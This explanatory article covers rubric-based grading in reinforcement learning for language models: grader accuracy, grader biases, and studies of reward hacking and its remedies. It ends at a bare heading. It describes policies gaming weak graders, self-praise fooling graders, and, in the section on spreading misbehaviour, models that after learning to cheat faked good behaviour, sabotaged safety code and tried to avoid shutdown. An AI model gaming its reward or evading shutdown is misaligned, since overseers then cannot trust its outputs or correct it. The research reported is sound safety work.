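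Like raw agreement between reviewers, the share of correct verdicts can mislead when one verdict is much commoner than the other. "Met" made up 77% of the physicians' verdicts that OpenAI collected to test HealthBench's grader. Researchers therefore often use the F1 score, which they calculate separately for each verdict. For "met" it is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where *TP* is the number of correct "met" verdicts, *FP* the number of false positives and *FN* the number of false negatives. For "not met", the number of correct "not met" verdicts replaces *TP*. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The table compares two made-up graders on 100 verdicts, 77 of which should be "met".

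| | Accepts everything | Makes 8 errors of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "met" verdicts | 77 | 69 |
| Correct "not met" verdicts | 0 | 15 |
| False positives | 23 | 8 |
| False negatives | 0 | 8 |
| Share correct | 77% | 84% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.77 |

The first grader is useless, yet its share of correct verdicts is only 7 points lower. Macro-F1 makes the difference obvious.

### HealthBench's grader and its physicians

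HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts. By OpenAI's measure, the grader agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, about as often as physicians agreed with one another.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians to find out why they had split on 22.5% of cases. Physicians' differing strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. When a patient doesn't mention whether she has symptoms, for example, doctors make different assumptions. Clearer prompts should help, but only somewhat, because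 missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation.

Newer models still make grading errors. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026), Han and Kim tested five graders, including Claude Opus 5.5 and a small GPT-6 model, on a sample of HealthBench's cases. The graders' majority verdict had a macro-F1 of 0.681. This isn't directly comparable with GPT-4.1's 0.709, because they used a smaller sample and left out cases on which the physicians tied. They also ran the models with little or no reasoning.

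Han and Kim then had a model rewrite the criteria on which the graders disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, the graders then agreed with one another more but came no closer to the human experts. A developer without human verdicts could easily have mistaken this for progress. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement improved. Tkachenko and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini, the grader in their Rubricon experiments, gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, but such consistency does not prove that a grader is accurate.

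Negative wording seems to cause some errors. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer asks the user no follow-up questions. Han and Kim tested it on a reply that contained only questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the reply failed, then marked the criterion as met. This is a single case, but it supports the advice to word a penalty as something the answer does.

### PaperBench's test and newer ones

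Grading is harder when the answer is a large body of code. Starace and colleagues tested graders for *PaperBench* on partial attempts to reproduce five machine-learning papers. People first marked every criterion. Each grader then judged one criterion at a time, with access to the paper, the rubric and the ten most relevant files.

| Grader | Macro-F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | – |
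| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini, which was nearly as good as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. They acknowledge it is less accurate than an expert and recommend testing it further with submissions designed to fool it.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 graders on research reports and on records of coding agents at work. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's success rates on criteria that the answer meets and on criteria that it doesn't. Guessing gives 50%, and the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored only 51.6% on research reports. The best grader for research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7%, and the best for coding, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%. Human annotators scored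 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best graders were about as accurate as people. But the researchers had removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check, and a developer's own rubrics may still contain such criteria.

Graders are much less accurate on disputed criteria. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted criteria by whether four models agreed about them. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84.4% on the easy criteria and 56.0% on the disputed ones. OpenAI's o3 reached 84.8% on the disputed ones, but it had helped set the verdicts used as the correct answers. People who checked a sample of those verdicts agreed with 85% of them, so some of the apparent errors may not be errors. Even so, a grader with good average accuracy can evidently be close to guessing on borderline cases. This matters for training because a policy partway to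 meeting a criterion produces many borderline answers.

### Bias toward length, self-praise and a grader's own family

Random grading errors largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but a bias, such as a preference for long answers, pushes the policy in the same direction every time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists length, flattery and self-praise among the features that researchers have found graders to favor.

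A longer answer may deserve a higher score because it has more room to meet the criteria, but an answer never deserves one for praising itself. A reply to the patient might end with "This explains what the test's accuracy figures mean" without having explained them, and a careless grader could accept the claim as the explanation. An earlier project, AdvancedIF, found that during training, models added long evaluations of their own answers that fooled the grader, and it proposed extra criteria to discourage this.

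Models used as graders can also favor their own answers or those of related models. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models grade one another's work. They compared how often each model passed its own failures with how often it passed those of unrelated models. On programming problems, where tests determine whether each criterion is met, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. Such errors were still rare, and 97% of its verdicts were correct. The difference may arise partly because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, but among problems of similar difficulty the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups.

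HealthBench has no such tests, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models as the standard. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than expected, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. Meta's Llama models did not favor themselves. The bias was larger on penalties than on other criteria, and larger for communication and emergency referrals than for accuracy. In tests of instruction following, a panel of models from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. All these tests used finished answers, so they don't show how much the bias affects training. The risk seems greatest when a model grades its own practice answers, as Kimi K2 did.

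### Training with a weak and a strong grader

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked grading errors during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 scientific ones. The rubrics came from a model-generated collection. In each field, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same.

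As a reference, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the policy's answers with the same rubrics, but its verdicts did not affect the reward. Before training, the researchers compared the graders' verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts.

| Grader and field | Agreed with the panel | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
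| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The errors here are shares of all verdicts. The two graders differed less when the researchers compared them with human experts. On a scale of 0 to 100, the weak grader's macro-F1 was 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the strong grader's was about 80 in both. The panel's members scored between 79 and 82, about the same as the strong grader. GPT-4o-mini is a realistic choice of weak grader, since Gunjal and colleagues used it for their main experiments.

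Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for criteria that the training grader had newly begun to credit and calculated how many of those credits the panel rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate:

$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

The sums cover every criterion *k* for each of 300 test prompts *i*, and *w* is the criterion's weight. *N* is 1 if the grader credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous check, and 0 otherwise. *J* is 1 if all three panel members reject it, and 0 otherwise.

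Suppose the policy's reply to the patient newly earns 5 points for the 9% figure, 2 for advising a repeat test and 2 for separating true positives from false positives. If the whole panel rejects only the last of these credits, the exploitation rate is 2/9, or 22%.

| Training grader | Rejected share of new credits, medicine | Rejected share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
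| Strong | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

The rise under the weak grader is more informative than the starting level of 39%, which probably includes some noise. A borderline criterion that gains credit, loses it and gains it again counts as new each time. The share could also rise without more exploitation if the policy runs out of real improvements. But under the weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's overall score leveled off, which also suggests exploitation.

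A grader that is merely lenient would add a similar amount to every score throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore treats a widening gap between the training grader's scores and a stronger grader's as the sign of reward hacking, and ignores any constant difference.

HealthBench, which uses physicians' rubrics with GPT-4.1 as the grader, provided a separate check. The model scored 21.4% before training. When trained with the weak grader, it peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. When trained with the strong grader, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450. Weak grading thus inflated the reward and also reversed some of the model's real progress.

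Larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, received higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rate under the weak medical grader again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the grader gave credit that the panel unanimously rejected. GPT-5.4 described why the grader was wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main kinds of error. The examples below illustrate these errors with the doctor's rubric.

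| Kind of error | Share | Criterion | What the reply says |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Explains that the test detects 90% of ill people and wrongly flags 9% of healthy ones | "The test detects 90% of people who have the disease." |
| The grader infers something the reply doesn't say | 34.6% | Advises a repeat test | "We'll look into this further when you come in." |
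| The grader accepts a related idea | 29.4% | Separates true positives from false positives | "No test is perfect, and this one can miss people who are ill." |

The last reply is about false negatives, which are a different problem from the one the patient has.

The weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types hardly changed with the grader, the field or the stage of training. The researchers conclude that the errors reflect general weaknesses in how models check answers against rubrics. The models that described and sorted the errors may have similar weaknesses, so the exact share of each type is less certain than the large difference in the number of false credits.

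Rubric writers can prevent some of these errors. The doctor could split her compound criterion about the test's accuracy figures into two criteria worth 1 point each. She could also make the repeat-test criterion stricter by requiring the reply to mention another test explicitly.

### When to stop training

The researchers could have used the panel to decide when to stop training, but that requires verdicts from three expensive models on every criterion at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues found a less expensive signal, which they call the self-internalization gap and compute from the policy's own probabilities.

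At each check, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the policy found those answers with the rubric in its prompt and without it:

$$\Delta=\text{mean}\,(\ell_{\text{without}}-\ell_{\text{with}})$$

Here ℓ is an answer's average log probability per token. Suppose an answer to the patient has an ℓ of −0.4 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, so the gap is −0.5. If training raises ℓ without the rubric to −0.6 and leaves ℓ with the rubric unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.2. The policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it.

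The gap kept closing until the end of training under the strong grader, but under the weak one it stopped closing or began to widen partway through. Within each run, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and both reached their best values within 100 steps of each other. The training reward did not show when the gap stopped closing, because the reward was highest at or near the end of every run.

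The method relies on the policy writing good answers when it can read the rubric. In these experiments it did, and the panel scored those answers far higher than the ones it wrote without the rubric. But all the policies came from the Qwen2.5 family, and the researchers ran each setting only once. The signal also can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it measures only how closely the policy has learned to follow the rubric.

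### Judges with and without the rubric

Finally, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model trained in the medical run with the strong grader to the same model before rubric training. The panel's three models served as judges. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

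| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

In science, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers only 37.6% of the time when it judged without the rubric, even though that model had been trained with the strong grader. Weak graders made the loss of quality worse, roughly doubling the drop in the medical model's overall rating. A better grader therefore helps, but it can't correct for what the rubric leaves out.

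The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the decline. The judges were told to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This favored the original model, because the trained model's medical answers were almost three times as long. Also, no doctors compared the answers. But all three judges found the same pattern, and a patient would care about factual correctness regardless of the judges' instructions.

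### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, several biases act at once, and nobody knows exactly when the policy begins to exploit them. Wang and colleagues, based mainly at Tsinghua University, made this exploitation easier to observe by planting a single known bias. One grader scored each answer normally. A second grader added a bonus of 0.5 to the reward if it found a particular feature, such as self-praise. The researchers could see when the policy began to exploit the bonus at the expense of the normal score.

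They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on general instructions and on HealthBench. Each run gave the bonus for one of four features. The table shows the training step at which hacking began.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instructions | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | No hacking | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| A particular format | 301 | No hacking |

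The policy started exploiting a feature sooner if it already tended to appear in good answers. Words of blessing fit naturally into a kind reply to a patient, so training on the normal score does little to discourage them. Self-praise was less common in good answers early in training, and the policy took much longer to exploit it. The hacking then spread faster when the model could produce the feature easily. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for the particular format, it succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the format also spread more slowly in training.

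Self-praise was harmful despite being discovered late. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. With bonuses for certain words or phrases of blessing, the model scored between 43 and 45, losing most of the gain from training without a bonus.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It can see the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not how much of each reward came from the bonus. It compares early answers with later ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and narrows down the step where the change began. Over the six runs with hacking, the best version's estimate of that step was off by an average of 20 steps. Versions of the coding agent Claude Code were off by 33 to 70 steps. Simpler monitors, which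 examined each step separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms. The planted bias was also unusually strong. With the doctor's rubric, a bonus of 0.5 would be worth more than the correct figure, which earns 5 of 13 points, or 0.38. A real grader's biases are probably smaller and mixed together, which would make them harder to find.

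### Whether learned gaming spreads

A model that learns to game one kind of test may also behave badly elsewhere. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on about a thousand demonstrations of harmless cheating. Each prompt set a small task, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and explained how the answer would be scored. The answer exploited the scoring method, for example by repeating the keywords that earned points. In the patient example, an equivalent reply would be a string of phrases such as "false positive" and "repeat test".

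The trained models also gamed other kinds of tests, and when they could choose a grader, they tended to choose less knowledgeable ones. GPT-4.1 also changed in ways unrelated to tests. It sometimes wrote about ruling as a dictator, gave users harmful advice or tried to avoid being shut down. But these models learned from demonstrations of deliberately obvious cheating, and a policy that discovers a grader's weakness through reinforcement learning might not change in the same way.

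In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks that it could cheat on. Once it had learned to cheat, it also became more likely to cooperate with malicious users and to fake good behavior. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats but not in all its work as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the other misbehavior, although the model still cheated.

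The last result suggests that the spread depends partly on what the behavior means in context, not just on the behavior itself. A policy that earns credit for half of a compound criterion normally can't see the rubric, so it has much less indication that it is cheating than a model that has read instructions for fooling a test. Its gaming may therefore be less likely to spread, but neither experiment tested this, because neither used a grader's verdicts on a hidden rubric as the reward.

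## When a rubric omits or adds up the wrong things

A rubric can reward bad answers even if the grader makes no mistakes. Every verdict under the doctor's rubric is correct, but the weighted sum is 0.62 for reply B, which never states the patient's chance of being ill, and 0.54 for the better reply, A, which does. A rubric can also leave something out. A reply that met all five positive criteria would score 1 even if it put the advice about a repeat test after ten paragraphs on rare diseases.

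### Educators' objections

Teachers encountered both problems long before AI companies bought rubrics. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that an essay's quality is not the sum of the qualities listed in a rubric. He describes essays that university teachers considered brilliant but could not mark as outstanding on every criterion, and others that did well on every criterion but were mediocre.

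One reason Sadler gives is that any list of criteria is only a sample of what matters. Lists for written work usually have 6 to 12 criteria, but he collected more than 50 from published lists. He also objects to adding up marks, because a sum is "fully compensatory", meaning that high marks on some criteria make up for low marks on others. He argues that an essay that barely addresses the question shouldn't get any credit for neat presentation. A conjunctive rule, which requires a minimum on every criterion, would prevent such compensation, but he doubts that any practical formula can match an expert's judgment of the whole.

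Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, support Sadler's account of how people mark. They asked twelve lecturers to think aloud while grading two assignments, and found that the lecturers judged each assignment as a whole. Many ignored the written criteria, and the others mostly used them afterward to check or justify a grade. Grades reached this way can still be wrong, and Sadler himself lists causes such as fatigue and bias.

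James Popham, an education professor at UCLA, was more concerned with whether rubrics help students learn. In *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), an article for the educators' association ASCD, he criticizes criteria that fit only one task, because students can't use them elsewhere. He also criticizes criteria that are too general to show students what makes an answer good. He recommends three to five criteria that a teacher can teach.

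Torrance (2007), in *Assessment as learning?*, studied colleges, workplace training and adult education. He found that clear criteria encouraged coaching and practice aimed at the assessment, and concluded that "criteria compliance" was replacing learning. However, Jönsson and Prins, in *Transparency in Assessment*, cite research in which explicit criteria improved students' performance and reduced their anxiety.

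Sadler's objections apply almost unchanged to models, because a policy's reward is often the kind of sum he criticizes. A policy also tries many thousands of answers, so it is more likely than a student to find one that scores well on the listed criteria but does the task badly.

Popham's complaint about task-specific criteria mostly doesn't apply here, because a policy learns general habits from thousands of different prompts. Gunjal and colleagues also got worse results from generic criteria than from criteria written for each prompt. Vague criteria remain a problem, because a policy can satisfy "is well organized" with the same bulleted summary every time. Torrance's objection still applies. Students work to the criteria because they have read them, but training reinforces whatever earns points, so hiding the criteria from a policy doesn't stop it from working to them.

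### Higher scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a September paper that came out of an internship at the Chinese company ByteDance, tests what a weighted sum does to medical answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts from RubricHub, a public collection whose rubrics typically have 20 to 30 criteria. They ran each setting three times. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then judged the policies' answers on two measures:

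- **Coverage** is the score on the criteria that physicians wrote for each HealthBench conversation. The researchers treat it as the kind of score that training raises and developers publish.
- **Appropriateness** is the score on the general criteria that HealthBench's physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Training did not use these criteria.

Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Mahmoud and colleagues attributed an earlier, similar reversal to what their rubrics left out, whereas in the newer paper the main explanation is the way rubric items are added up.

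The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. One test user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for the case. One requires a clear and suitably urgent referral, and the other requires the reply to ask for the facts that decide whether the baby needs emergency care or to cover the likely possibilities.

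When the researchers repeated the runs and saved the model every 50 steps, appropriateness fell mostly in the first 50 steps, from 55.8 to 35.9, and ended at 23.8 after 300.

Their explanation is that a summed score gives the same credit for meeting a criterion however hard it is to meet. Deciding whether a patient needs an ambulance takes medical reasoning, but a reminder to drink water is easy to add. If both carry the same weight, training will favor the reminder.

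The researchers checked this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while removing the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. An answer could therefore lose its main advice, gain one medical term and still score about 6 points higher. Recommending a needless, risky test changed the reward by 0.3 points. A paraphrase with the same meaning changed it by about 1 point, so the effects of removing the advice and adding the test are negligible.

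### Controls for length, weights, grader and data

Long answers, badly chosen weights or a policy that had moved too far from the original model might also have caused the decline. The researchers changed these one at a time while keeping the weighted sum.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
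| Half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| New weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model, β = 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| The same penalty, β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed appropriateness. The shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this control doesn't prove that length is harmless. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and giving no credit for formatting or duplicates didn't help either. The strong penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the model from changing much.

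The choice of judge affects the size of the decline but not its direction. Appropriateness fell by 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, 19 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, and 8 with Doubao-lite, a relative of the training grader. No physicians judged these answers. On HealthBench's test for graders, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a macro-F1 of 0.62 against physicians' verdicts, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

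To check the data, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on RubricHub's example answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage to about 35, so fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning on both measures. Performance fell elsewhere, including by 12 points on GPQA Diamond for the 8-billion-parameter model. The result suggests that the prompts and rubrics weren't harmful in themselves.

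### Results in science, conversation and writing

The researchers also trained models on science questions, general conversation and writing. For these comparisons, they measured appropriateness with four criteria that fit any field: whether the answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, avoids padding, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. Two judges also compared the answers without a rubric. The percentages leave out ties and inconsistent verdicts.

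| Field | Change in appropriateness after training | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Conversation | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The judges' verdicts on science differed sharply. Where DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers, it rated almost all of them as padded. It apparently gave completeness more weight than brevity, while GPT-5.6-luna didn't. Either weighting is reasonable, because a student who wants an overview may welcome material that a specialist would skip.

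Science rubrics were harder to exploit by name-dropping. In 195 of 300 edits, naming an item left the reward unchanged, because the criteria required things such as a derivation. But adding correct, unrequested material raised the reward in every field, by 10.8 points in science and 22.7 in medicine.

It isn't clear why writing improved. The science rubrics also averaged 7.5 criteria, compared with 27 to 32 for the others, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the field from that of the rubric's form.

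### Criteria that count only together

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, is close to Sadler's conjunctive rule. Before training, a model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups. In medicine these follow the stages of a doctor's work, such as ruling out emergencies and planning tests. A group earns its points only if the answer meets all of its criteria:

$$r_{\text{group}}=\frac{W_1 g_1+\dots+W_K g_K}{W_1+\dots+W_K},\qquad g_k=\prod_{j\in G_k}q_j,\qquad W_k=\sum_{j\in G_k}|w_j|$$

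Here *K* is the number of groups, *G*ₖ is the set of criteria in group *k*, and *q*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets a positive criterion or avoids a penalized fault, and 0 otherwise. The product *g*ₖ is 1 only if every *q*ⱼ in the group is 1. The group's weight, *W*ₖ, is the sum of the absolute values of its criteria's weights.

The doctor could group the 9% figure, the separation of true from false positives, and the penalty for saying 90%, giving that group a weight of 5 + 2 + 4 = 11. The repeat test, the accuracy figures and the patient's worry would form a second group with a weight of 6.

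| Reply | Weighted sum | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| A: gives 9% and separates true from false positives | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| B: meets every positive criterion except the figure | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| C: meets every positive criterion | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D: says only that her chance is 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Says only "About 9%" | 0.38 | 0 |

A now scores higher than B. If the policy wrote A, B, C and D for the same prompt, GRPO would give A an advantage of +0.40 and B −0.40, instead of the 0 and +0.22 they got under the sum. The last row shows a drawback: a correct but blunt reply now scores no higher than the frightening wrong one.

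Grouping also changes what a criterion is worth as the policy improves. If the policy meets each criterion *j* independently with probability *p*ⱼ, the average reward rises with that probability at the rate

$$\frac{W_k}{W_1+\dots+W_K}\;\prod_{m\in G_k,\;m\ne j}p_m$$

Under the sum, advising a repeat test is always worth 2/13, or 0.15. In the doctor's second group, it is worth more when the policy meets the other two criteria more often: 0.09 if it meets each half the time, and 0.29 if it meets each 90% of the time.

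Grouping can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions. ProRubric therefore rewrites each group as a paragraph ending in a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. The doctor's second group might end with "Fails if the advice to repeat the test comes after material the patient didn't ask for." In the editing experiment, naming an item didn't raise the score once the original criteria were grouped. With the rewritten groups and their failure clauses, a needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points.

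In one of the paper's examples, about a car accident victim with neck and abdominal pain, ProRubric turns 32 criteria into four groups. An answer fails the emergency group if it treats the situation as non-urgent, which is a sensible rule, but it also fails if it omits advice not to eat or drink. Some doctors would forgive that omission. A questionable requirement does more harm in a group than when criteria are scored separately and added up, because failing it can cancel all the group's points. The researchers' automatic checks cover only the form of the groups, not whether they are medically correct.

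| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, most failure clauses removed | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |
| ProRubric plus the penalty for moving away, β = 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 |

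Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Giving one overall mark for the whole rubric worked as well as ProRubric, a finding consistent with Gunjal and colleagues' results. An all-or-nothing rule therefore isn't essential, and the main benefit seems to come from no longer adding up separate scores for each criterion.

The extra criterion tested whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person asking. Adding it to the ordinary sum helped almost as much as grouping did. The researchers leave it out of their method because it is so close to what the physicians' criteria test. But the result suggests that omissions from the rubric mattered about as much as adding up the scores in this experiment, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation may also be partly right.

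None of these models got back to the untrained model's score of 54.1. ProRubric still adds up its groups' scores, so extra material can raise the total, and the model trained with it wrote answers averaging 9,800 characters. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric model's answers to the untrained model's, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's 80% of the time. The version with a mild penalty looks like the best compromise, since it kept most of the original appropriateness and gained about 4 points of coverage.

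In the other fields, ProRubric reduced the loss of appropriateness to 3.7 points in science and 0.3 in conversation, and appropriateness rose by 24.3 points in writing. In science, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 points, so the rewriting mattered there. ProRubric did slightly worse than the sum on ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of a research topic. A long list of separate points may be the right thing to reward for such tasks.

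### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* takes a simpler approach. At each training step, it removes a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria, so no single trick raises the score every time. It grades all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable.

The researchers, mainly at Scale AI, tested Qwen3-8B on new questions with two judges, the training grader GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. Without dropout, the score Claude gave its medical answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. Over steps 400 to 600, Claude's scores averaged 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% with about half the criteria dropped. In science, the averages were 50.4% and 57.4%.

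Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, Claude's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could afford the stronger judge might do about as well by stopping training at the peak.

Repeated criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states a requirement twice and each copy has a 50% chance of removal, the requirement disappears only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes near-duplicates together, which improved the scores further.

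Over many steps, though, the policy is scored by the same sum with the same omissions. If a step removed only the doctor's criterion for the 9% figure, B would score 1 and A would score 0.25.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Developers can also look for omissions before training begins. *Making Assessment Meaningful with Rubrics* (2024) reports a rule of thumb from the educator Grant Wiggins: if a student can score high on every criterion and still do the task badly, the criteria are wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have models apply much the same test:

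1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious fault.
2. A grader checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms the fault.
3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
4. The revision stands only if the answer now loses points and a reviewer model approves the new criteria.

The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, the original rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric catches the error about Asia.

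Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the prompt identified the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method's rubrics and 77.1% for the repaired ones. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

An attack succeeds only if the faulty answer gets full marks, so this process would never flag B, which gets 62% but still outscores A. The same model is also used as the attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer, so a fault it can't detect will probably remain after every round.

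### Changing the rubric during training

No one can foresee every trick a policy will learn, so some systems revise the criteria as the policy changes. Shan and Shao describe one such system, EvoLM, which replaced a vague criterion such as "Ensure mathematical accuracy" with one containing the answer, 144, and how to derive it. A doctor could do something similar by hand. Once the policy reliably gave the patient the right figure, she could read new answers and add a criterion against burying the advice.

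Shan and Shao warn that revising rubrics automatically risks feedback loops between the policy and the rubric, criteria whose meaning drifts, and dependence on the model that does the judging.

They propose measuring drift by having the current grader repeatedly score the same fixed set of answers:

$$\text{drift}(c,t)=1-\text{corr}\big(s_t(c),\,s_0(c)\big)$$

Here *s*₀(*c*) and *s*ₜ(*c*) are the scores for criterion *c* at the start and at step *t*. Drift is 0 when the two are perfectly correlated, and a rising value would be a reason for a person to check the criterion. This proposal has no experimental support yet. It would also miss anything the rubric omitted from the start.

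### Adjusting scores for length

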